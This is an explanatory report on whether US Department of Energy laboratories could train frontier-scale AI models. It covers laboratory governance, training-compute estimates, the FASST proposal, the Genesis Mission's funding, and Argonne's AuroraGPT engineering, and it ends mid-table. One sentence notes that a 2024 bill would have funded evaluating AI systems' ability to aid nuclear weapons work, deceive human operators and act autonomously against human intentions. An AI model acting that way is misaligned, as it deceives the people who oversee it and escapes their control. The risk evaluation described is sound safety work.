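# US Department of Energy national laboratories as developers of frontier-scale AI models

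## What the DOE laboratories are and what counts as frontier scale

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for energy policy, the nuclear weapons stockpile and much of the government's research in physics, chemistry and computing. It owns 17 national laboratories. Three of them (Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne in Illinois and Lawrence Livermore in California) house supercomputers with tens of thousands of AI-capable processors each. Since 2024 the department has proposed or begun several programmes to train large AI models, starting with a plan called FASST. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the plan's aim as "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems".

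Whether the government could use its own machines to train a model like those of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic depends largely on arithmetic and on who gets time on the computers. It is harder to determine who would be accountable for the model's safety, because most of the people who would train it do not work for the government.

### Who owns, funds and runs a laboratory

DOE owns the facilities and the computers, though several laboratories stand on university land (SLAC in California, for instance, is on Stanford's). Congress funds the work through yearly appropriations, and private organisations run the laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017) describes such centres as government-owned and contractor-operated. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page defines their purpose as meeting a special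 long-term research need that the government's in-house staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet effectively. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are FFRDCs. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government both owns and operates, according to Bureauify's *DOE National Laboratories*.

The use of contractors to run the laboratories dates from the Second World War, when the Army's Manhattan Engineer District hired companies and universities to run the sites that built the atomic bomb. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. A Department of Energy guide to these contracts quotes the reasoning of the time, which was that having contractors rather than civil servants carry out the agency's mission would reconcile the government's monopoly on fissionable material with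 a free-enterprise economy.

The division of labour between the government and its contractors has changed little. According to the DOE Office of Science, the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs for security, safety and the prudent use of money, while the contractor handles day-to-day operations. The contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, requires the University of California to accomplish the missions and programmes that the Department of Energy assigns.

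These relationships last a long time. UChicago Argonne LLC, a company the University of Chicago set up for the purpose, won the Argonne contract in a 2006 competition with a base term of five years. It earned all fifteen possible extensions and then received five more years without competition, which extends the contract to September 2031, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016) reports that the federal government spent almost $19 billion on 22 DOE contracts of this type in fiscal year 2015, a total that includes other DOE sites as well as laboratories.

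A researcher who trains a language model at Argonne works for UChicago Argonne LLC and uses a DOE-owned computer for a programme that DOE assigns and Congress funds. If an AI law places duties on "the developer", at least two parties, the company and DOE, could count as the developer.

Different parts of DOE oversee different laboratories:

| Overseer within DOE | Laboratories |
| --- | --- |
| Office of Science (10) | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson |
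| National Nuclear Security Administration (3) | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia |
| Other DOE offices (4) | Idaho, National Energy Technology Laboratory, National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly National Renewable Energy Laboratory), Savannah River |

The top two rows matter most for AI training, and they work quite differently. The Office of Science runs its big computers as user facilities. Scientists from universities, companies and other agencies apply for time, reviewers rank the proposals, and the winners receive an allotment of node-hours (a node-hour is one computing node used for one hour). Those who intend to publish their results generally pay nothing. The supercomputers Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Aurora, at Argonne, both work this way, so any single project gets a share of the machine's time each year.

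The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Its three laboratories design and maintain the warheads, and they have relied heavily on simulation since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. Livermore's El Capitan runs these simulations on a classified network, and a smaller related system, Tuolumne, is used for unclassified research. Outsiders cannot apply for time on El Capitan as they can on Frontier, and they would learn much less about a model that NNSA trained on El Capitan than about one trained on Frontier.

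For the current programme, the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy has grouped staff from all 17 laboratories into teams for data, infrastructure, models, national challenges and partnerships.

### How to count training compute

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text that software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each next token. After every batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. Reinforcement learning comes next. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

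The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. For pretraining there is a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as many, or 4.

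Take Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps the most widely used public database of training compute, lists the same figure.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks called "experts". A small routing component picks a few experts for each token. Only the parameters active for a given token take part in the computation, so N in the formula must count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much. An announcement that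 gives only the total is therefore little help in estimating compute.

Compute can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run in seconds, and utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run actually achieves. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 of them would need about three months to perform 10^26 operations. DOE's largest machines have at least roughly that many processors, so it is reasonable to ask whether the laboratories could train models at this scale. However, their processors are different, and a user facility does not normally give one project the whole machine for months.

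### The yardsticks and the largest known runs

The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while American laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. By the American standard, a model is at frontier scale if its training took at least that much compute. The term is unrelated to the supercomputer called Frontier. Llama 3.1-405B falls short of the American threshold by a factor of 2.6. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

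Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models show how the largest runs grew:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
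| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 |

Some rows are more reliable than others. For Llama and Grok-3, Epoch AI worked from reported details such as data size, hardware and training time. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute it knew, this method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so GPT-4.5 could be above or below 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 figure speculative.

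As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest publicly known training run. This seems odd because Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the record would now be about 5 × 10^27.

Part of the explanation is that companies rarely publish these figures, and a bigger run may well have happened unannounced. But companies also changed what they spend compute on. According to Epoch AI's analysis, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the stages after pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone if it had followed the old pattern, in which each GPT generation was about a hundred times the size of the last.

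### How the threshold and the frontier came apart

When GPT-4 was the leading model, 10^26 FLOP was about five times the compute used to train any existing model. Grok-3 was the first model known to exceed that threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. On that forecast, many models above the threshold would soon be well behind the leading ones.

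On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. These include models that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic attributes the lower compute to better algorithms. In the same report, Kaplan suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

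*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports from McCandlish's follow-up that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply there that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov guesses that the company's next big pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is an outsider's inference from prices and hardware and may be well off, but it is consistent with the very largest runs continuing to grow while many leading models stay below the legal threshold.

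Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's underlying figures are somewhat more credible if it is arguing for a rule that would burden it more than its rivals.

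A DOE laboratory could use more than 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model, or build a strong one with fewer. Doing so with fewer depends on efficient training methods, many of which companies keep secret, so a laboratory working from published research would probably need more compute than Anthropic for the same result.

A laboratory would also need compute for more than the final training run. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of each company's spending on research compute. The rest goes to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A laboratory with exactly 10^26 FLOP available could not responsibly use all of it on one attempt.

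### A supercomputer, a scientific model and a frontier model

Building a very large computer, training a very large scientific model and training a general-purpose model at frontier scale are separate achievements, though public discussion of the DOE programmes often treats each as implying the next.

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, orders them by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, the precision that physical simulation needs. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and the companies with the biggest AI clusters have little reason to submit results. A machine can therefore lead the list and still be smaller, for AI purposes, than a data centre that does not appear on it. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

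The term "foundation model" causes the most confusion. It means a model trained on broad data that others then adapt to many tasks. At DOE, the term includes models that take in weather records or molecular structures and do not generate language. Such a model can be the largest in its field and still be small by AI companies' standards. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing, it found none. Parameter counts can also mislead. If engineers tested a machine by training a trillion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, with every parameter active, the run would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 800 times less than frontier scale. The uses that DOE named for FASST, such as new battery materials, smarter electricity grids and fusion, might not require frontier-scale models.

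A general-purpose model learns from text, code and images on nearly every subject, and can then debug software, explain a tax form or suggest a way to synthesize a chemical. That breadth makes it valuable and is also why lawmakers worry about misuse. Parts of the Genesis Mission seem to call for such a model. The mission's models team is to turn AI into "active collaborators" that form hypotheses and carry out experiments, which takes general reasoning as well as scientific data. But the mission's partners include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, so DOE could use a frontier-scale model in its laboratories without having trained one.

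## From the FASST proposal to the Genesis Mission

The idea that DOE should train large AI models itself took shape in workshops that its laboratories held in 2022, under the guidance of the Office of Science and NNSA. Six laboratory managers, including Rick Stevens of Argonne, led the work. Their 2023 report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema et al.), set out six broadly applicable approaches for DOE to develop, including fast AI substitutes for physical simulations, robotic laboratories, and foundation models that would discover, integrate and synthesise scientific knowledge. The managers also argued that the most promising advances in AI come from scale, so they were in effect asking for large scientific models with uses in many fields.

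Carter and colleagues argued that DOE should do this work because companies were driving much of the progress in AI, with aims that only partly matched the department's. DOE also had Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, and had just finished organising more than a thousand people to write software for machines of that class. But Carter and colleagues acknowledged that AI researchers were leaving the laboratories and universities for industry, which made it much harder for the laboratories to compete with companies.

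### FASST

DOE turned these ideas into a proposed programme in 2024. The name FASST stands for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology. The first announcement came in May, covered in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), and DOE published a roadmap on July 16. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, lists the plan's four pillars:

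- **Data:** a repository of classified and unclassified DOE datasets, prepared for AI training.
- **Computing:** "frontier-scale" infrastructure, including new supercomputers and partnerships with companies.
- **Models:** safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems, including frontier models for science.
- **Applications:** use of those models in particular scientific fields.

A diagram of FASST from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) shows two streams of training data, one of scientific datasets in fields from cosmology to fusion and the other of ordinary text and code, including news, history, law and software repositories. Training on both streams, using the largest DOE and NNSA supercomputers, would produce two families of foundation models, one for open science and one for national security. Scientists would then adapt these models to narrower tasks. Because the models would learn from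 news, law and code as well as physics data, they would be much closer to a commercial language model than to a weather model.

Stevens estimated that FASST needed "on the order of 2,000 more staff" to develop and evaluate new models, according to comments that the software trade group SIIA (2024) sent to DOE. His laboratory had already begun work on a language model called AuroraGPT.

### The bill that would have paid for it

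On July 10, 2024, six days before the roadmap came out, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024). As introduced, the bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, $12 billion in all. An authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money later, so FASST could have remained unfunded even if the bill had passed. Manchin argued, Utility Dive reported, that using the existing laboratories would be faster and cheaper for taxpayers than starting from scratch.

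The bill gave DOE three years to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models" for science and national security. It also called for at least eight AI centres at the laboratories and at least 500 new researchers, a quarter of Stevens's figure. A separate programme would evaluate the risks of AI systems, including their ability to help with nuclear weapons, deceive human operators and act autonomously against human intentions.

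The bill's definition of "frontier AI" expressly included any model with more than a trillion parameters. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a trillion parameters, all of them active, this gives:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just above frontier scale, but the definition also covered mixture-of-experts models of the same size. These can take far less compute to train, so DOE could have met the definition without coming near 10^26 FLOP.

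The Senate energy committee approved a rewritten version of the bill in November 2024, and it went onto the Senate's calendar on November 21. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), lists no later action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. FASST had no funding as of November 2024, when DOE was still collecting public comments on it. Lockwood describes the Genesis Mission as FASST's replacement after the Biden administration left office.

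### The 2025 budget law

Congress funded DOE models the next year, though with much less money, through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package of July 2025. Section 50404, which appears in AGORA's database of AI laws as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), appropriated $150 million, available until September 30, 2026. It directed the Secretary of Energy to have the laboratories work with industry to clean and structure DOE's scientific data for AI. It also directed the Secretary to "initiate seed efforts" for self-improving AI models for science and engineering.

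Section 50404 does not define "self-improving", which in discussions of AI risk usually means that an AI system helps to build a more capable successor. The sentence that uses the term specifies only that DOE's curated data will power the models, so a model that researchers regularly retrain on new experimental results might well qualify. eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models* describes DOE's plan to carry out the section through a public-private consortium that would both prepare the data and develop the models.

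### The executive order and its deadlines

President Trump signed the White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) on November 24, 2025. It compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and instructs the Secretary of Energy to set up an American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine computers, datasets, AI agents, predictive models and automated laboratories for researchers to use together.

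The platform's required parts include DOE supercomputers and secure cloud systems "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference" (inference means running a trained model). They also include "domain-specific foundation models" for the scientific fields the mission covers. The order has security provisions, but nothing like the AI risk programme in the 2024 bill.

Most of the order's deadlines run from the day of signing:

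| Due | Task for the Secretary of Energy | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges | DOE published a list in mid-February |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify computing resources in government and industry | Order does not require publication |
| March 24 (120 days) | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan for adding more data | Order does not require publication |
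| July 22 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Order does not require publication |
| August 21 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge | DOE unveiled the platform during the mission's first year |
| November 24 (1 year) | Report to the President on progress | Order does not require publication |

DOE's list of challenges became public about three weeks after the deadline, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026). DOE may still have met the deadline, because the order called for submitting the list to the President's science adviser, not publishing it. Other agencies then joined a longer process. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out 18 challenges, from childhood cancer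 to the design of nuclear weapon components.

The August deadline matters most, since it concerns a working system. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the platform's unveiling among the mission's first-year achievements. It is less clear whether DOE had the platform working on one of the challenges by August 21. Under the order, the Secretary only had to "seek to" demonstrate this, and only if money was available.

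### The science cloud and the models consortium

Two programmes that DOE funded in December 2025 carry out much of the work on infrastructure, data and models. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) calls each of them a "cornerstone" of the mission.

The American Science Cloud (AmSC) hosts AI models and scientific data, mainly to distribute them to laboratories, companies and other researchers. The idea comes from Section 50404, which defines such a cloud as a system of government, academic and private infrastructure and requires DOE to share its new models through the cloud. Although AmSC is central to the effort, the administration requested no money for it in its fiscal year 2027 budget (APS News, 2026).

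Teams in the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) are to build self-improving models from DOE's data and develop basic capabilities that several scientific fields can share. DOE also funded 14 robotics projects and 37 smaller "foundational AI" awards, whose recipients prepare data and refine models for particular uses.

The December package totaled just over $320 million. Lockwood's page about the mission puts AmSC's share at $40 million and ModCon's at $30 million. Renting 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, roughly what a 10^26 FLOP run requires, would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The laboratories have their own supercomputers and would not need to rent, but ModCon's $30 million, which also has to pay for staff and data work, looks like a budget for several modest models.

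### Appropriations, requests and pledges

News reports have attached sums from $293 million to $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. These are different kinds of money, and DOE controls only some of it:

| Amount | What it is | Status | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150 million | Section 50404, for data and models | Appropriated | AGORA |
| $320 million | Awards of December 2025 | Paid from appropriations, including the 2025 budget law | Department of Energy |
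| $293 million | Call for research proposals, March 2026 | Existing DOE research money, by Lockwood's account | Lockwood |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from over 15 federal agencies, July 2026 | Pledges, partly from future budgets | White House |
| $2.5 billion | Commitments from companies, as of November 2026 | Largely computing, model access and other help in kind | Wilkinson |
| $1.2 billion | Request for DOE's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | Rejected by both chambers | Wilkinson |
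| $467.8 million | Senate draft for Genesis work in three DOE offices, fiscal 2027 | Not enacted | Wilkinson |

The March call drew more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. In July, DOE chose 278 projects, many of them small. The call offered first-phase grants of under $1 million for six to nine months and larger second-phase grants for several years. The biggest award, for AI in nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) says this is about a fifth of the total, which implies roughly $300 million for all 278.

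In October DOE added six first-phase projects and 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million, and reported a first-year total of 297 projects. If the announcements do not overlap, DOE has awarded somewhat less than $800 million under the Genesis name since December 2025, spread across hundreds of teams and, in some cases, several years.

The $5 billion is much harder to trace. The White House describes it as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities from the participating agencies, without saying how much comes from each. AIP reported that DOE put in more than $250 million, that NASA expected to contribute over $100 million over a few years, and that the Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027. These add up to about $1.9 billion, most of which depended on a budget that Congress had not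 yet passed. The rest may be real, but if an agency counts existing grants or the use of a facility as its contribution, DOE gets no money from it to train a model.

Company commitments have a similar problem. Microsoft's $60 million, for instance, consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and adoption support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Google's $40 million consists of AI tokens and cloud credits, which are much more useful to a scientist who wants to run Google's models than to a laboratory that wants to train a competing one.

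For fiscal year 2027, the administration wanted to take its $1.2 billion from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, and APS News reported that the money would go to supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. This sum would have increased DOE's capacity to train large models more than any other in the table. Congress has not agreed on a replacement, and DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and director of the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of money is keeping the mission's impact smaller than it should be.

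### Where the research money came from

Some scientists and members of Congress think Genesis has been growing at the expense of other research. Lockwood makes the charge most directly. As he understands it, DOE funded the $293 million March call by taking money from its programme offices' research budgets, relabelling it as Genesis money and having researchers from those same offices compete to get it back. David Almeida (2026) reports that nuclear physicists at the laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third, even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's total roughly steady. Almeida was writing on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, so the figure needs a better source.

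Related complaints concern the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much university research. Members of Congress questioned Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, about a *Nature* report that some $1.5 billion of NSF money was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. According to the university-industry group UIDP, Kratsios replied that the White House does not choose which NSF proposals get funded and referred questions about allocation to NSF. His reply did not address the complaint, which was about how much money NSF had left for other proposals.

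In an interview for AIP, Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office is diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The critics accuse DOE both of diverting money from nuclear physics to AI and of relabelling work it already funded as part of Genesis. Diversion would mean that Genesis gained what the physicists lost, whereas if DOE only relabelled existing work, they lost little and Genesis is smaller than it looks. There is good evidence of relabelling in the December package. By Lockwood's breakdown, $79 million went to SciDAC, a scientific computing programme, and $16 million to DIII-D, a fusion experiment. Both are much older than Genesis, and together they account for about 30% of the package. The evidence for diversion is weaker, though funding a large new priority from a fixed budget has to reduce funding for something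 else.

The wider budget makes this worse. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) contrasts the March call with significant cuts at the agencies leading the AI work. Representative Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House Energy Subcommittee, was enthusiastic about Genesis at a hearing but objected that the administration had also proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science for 2026 and "fired world-class scientists", according to AIP. For 2027 the administration requested a 15% cut to the office. AIP reported that the House Appropriations Committee instead proposed a 1% increase and asked DOE for a briefing on how much support it expects Genesis to need.

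### Attempts to write the mission into law

The Genesis Mission is based on an executive order, which the next president could revoke. FASST, which Congress never authorised, did not outlast the administration that proposed it. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor" and says it cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it.

Representative Kennedy of Utah introduced a bill to do so, U.S. Congress' *GENESIS Act* (2025), on December 2, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. Its main provision gives the order "the force and effect of law". As of January 2026, the bill had two Republican co-sponsors, no Democratic ones and no recorded action beyond its introduction, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025). Passing it would protect the mission from a future president but would not fund it,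 because the order makes its own implementation subject to appropriations.

*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Congress require clear, concrete goals before supporting the mission, and that DOE be selective about which parts of the platform it develops. Being selective could well mean leaving general-purpose models to companies.

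### Is a frontier-scale model among the goals?

Neither Section 50404 nor the executive order commits DOE to training a general-purpose model at frontier scale. Section 50404 pays for "seed efforts" on models for science and engineering. The order mentions large-scale training only as a capability the platform's computers must have, and DOE could meet that requirement with a company's cloud. The only foundation models the platform must provide are domain-specific. Neither text sets a target for parameters, FLOP or performance.

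The 18 challenges announced in July are similar. Several call for training models, for example on veterans' health records or on data about rare childhood cancers. Only the microelectronics challenge mentions "frontier AI", which DOE is to pair with data from chip fabrication and testing. DOE could use a model licensed from a company for this. The 2024 bill came closest to requiring a frontier model, with its three-year deadline and trillion-parameter definition, but it never became law.

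The order does not, however, prevent DOE from attempting a frontier-scale model. It directs the mission to train "scientific foundation models" and leaves their size to the department, so the Secretary could approve a very large run without new legislation if the money and machine time were available. In some respects, DOE has already gone further than the texts require. The mission has a model built with companies, Genesis-Science-1, which is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and run it. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a regularly updated page, also lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which opened for applications in August 2026.

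DOE's language has become more ambitious. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), published in October, says that the new projects will advance "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science. The projects do not aim to build superintelligence in the usual AI research sense, a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. One team will build a simulation of a fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures to train models for crop engineering, and a third will design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

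The announcement appears to use "SI" as a new name for AI. Several research teams have "AI" in their project titles, but DOE describes the same projects using "SI". Gil also says the second-phase teams have already shown what SI can do for their research, which makes sense only if SI includes the AI tools that scientists were using before October.

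## AuroraGPT and language-model training on Aurora

AuroraGPT is Argonne's project to train its own language models as research assistants, mostly on the Aurora supercomputer. It is probably the best public evidence of how far a DOE laboratory can get in pretraining models from scratch, because its engineers have described their failures in as much detail as their results.

### From a trillion parameters to seven billion

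In May 2023, Argonne announced that it would build a series of generative AI models for science with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel, which made Aurora's processors. The models would be trained on general text, code, scientific papers and structured data, and would have up to 1 trillion parameters, according to Intel's *Broad, Open HPC+AI Portfolio Powers Performance, Generative AI for Science* (2023). That November, Intel said that Aurora could handle a trillion-parameter model on 64 nodes, and that Argonne had run four copies at once on 256 nodes. This showed that such a model would fit and run on Aurora, but fell far short of training one to completion. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* nevertheless reported that scientists were training a trillion-parameter model and might need months to finish.

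Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview* dates the project to March 2024. In a talk that month titled *AuroraGPT*, Foster (2024) listed planned models with 7 billion, 70 billion, 200 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The last of three phases, in 2025 and 2026, was to produce advanced models that handle several kinds of scientific data as well as text.

Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, describes the project as funded through LDRD (Laboratory Directed Research and Development), under which a laboratory spends part of its budget on research of its own choosing. The project later received supercomputer time through INCITE, the DOE programme that awards large allocations on its biggest machines. It was one of 34 INCITE projects on Aurora when the machine opened to general users in January 2025, according to Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025), in *Aurora*. The INCITE project page, Argonne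 Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT*, lists planned model sizes from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters and describes AuroraGPT as a pilot for the kind of general-purpose scientific model envisioned under FASST.

By August 2026, the largest model that Argonne had reported pretraining to the end had 7 billion parameters.

### Turning papers and data into training text

To add to what companies have already trained on, a laboratory needs text that companies lack or have not prepared well. Thakur describes a plan to combine about 2 trillion tokens of general text with some 100 million scientific papers and data from DOE facilities. Most papers come as PDFs, which store the positions of characters on a page, so software that extracts the text often scrambles equations and columns. Because good extraction programs are slow and fast ones make mistakes, Argonne wrote AdaParse, which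 estimates how difficult each document is and chooses a suitable program.

The same paper may appear as a preprint, a journal article and an entry in several larger collections. Training on duplicates wastes compute and makes a model more likely to memorise passages. The standard method for finding them reduces each document to a short fingerprint and searches an index for similar ones, but the index becomes unmanageable with hundreds of millions of documents. Argonne's LSHBloom replaces the index with Bloom filters, compact arrays of bits used to check whether a fingerprint has probably appeared before. Thakur reports that LSHBloom is 270% faster than the standard method and just as accurate.

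Databases of genes or chemical compounds have to be converted to text before a language model can learn from them. Filling in a template for each record would produce millions of nearly identical sentences, so the team has an existing language model write a description of each record instead. The team instructs it to rely heavily on the record and to consider every field, since models otherwise tend to skip some. The instructions also specify a perspective, because a virologist and a geneticist would want different information from the same entry. The risk is that the writing model adds mistakes that AuroraGPT then learns as facts.

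Little of this work seems to have reached the project's longest run. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) reports that this run trained a 2-billion-parameter model entirely on public collections. The first 7 trillion tokens came from two mixes by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, and the rest came from Nvidia's collections of mathematics and code. These collections also contain scientific papers, but any university could download the same data. In December 2025, *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025) still listed accumulating more than 20 trillion tokens of scientific text and data as a goal. One of AuroraGPT's stated purposes is to find out how much full papers and structured datasets improve a model over web text alone, but this can't be determined from its longest run.

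### Pretraining and fine-tuning

For pretraining, Argonne adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a program that splits the training of a language model across many processors. Foreman and colleagues write that it was then the only such program that ran at scale on Intel's processors and could divide a model in the necessary ways. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's case study *AuroraGPT*, the developers took the design of Meta's Llama 3 and changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora's hardware.

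Some of the early delays came before training started. Each batch of text has to contain web pages, code, papers and so on in fixed proportions, so the program first builds an index of which passages go into which batch. The original version did this on a single device and took about an hour for 2 trillion tokens. Argonne divided the work among many processors and cut the time to about two minutes. An hour's wait is a serious obstacle for engineers who have to restart repeatedly while debugging the data pipeline, though it matters little in a run that lasts weeks.

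Starting the program was slow for a similar reason. Loading PyTorch, the standard AI software library, opens thousands of small files, and when 50,000 processes do it at once they overwhelm the shared storage. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a tool that copies the software to a few nodes, which pass it on to others until every node has its own copy. Copying it to 4,096 nodes took about 12.5 minutes.

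In early 2026 the team moved to torchtitan, a newer program from the developers of PyTorch. It is easier to extend and can train mixture-of-experts models, but it changes often, and Argonne has to maintain its own version for Intel's processors. Foreman counts 46 updates in seven weeks. After each one, the team repeats a 50-step training run and checks that the results match the previous ones bit for bit.

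A pretrained model only continues text, so the project also fine-tunes its models to answer questions. It first trains them on example instructions and answers, then on judgements of which answers people prefer. Thakur said that the team needed more conversations about science for this stage, and hoped to collect some from laboratory researchers.

### What Argonne has trained

The table combines the 7-billion-parameter run from Foreman's 2025 talk with the runs he reported in August 2026. The compute figures come from C ≈ 6ND, with every parameter counted as active.

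| Model | Nodes | Tokens processed | Status | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10^26 |
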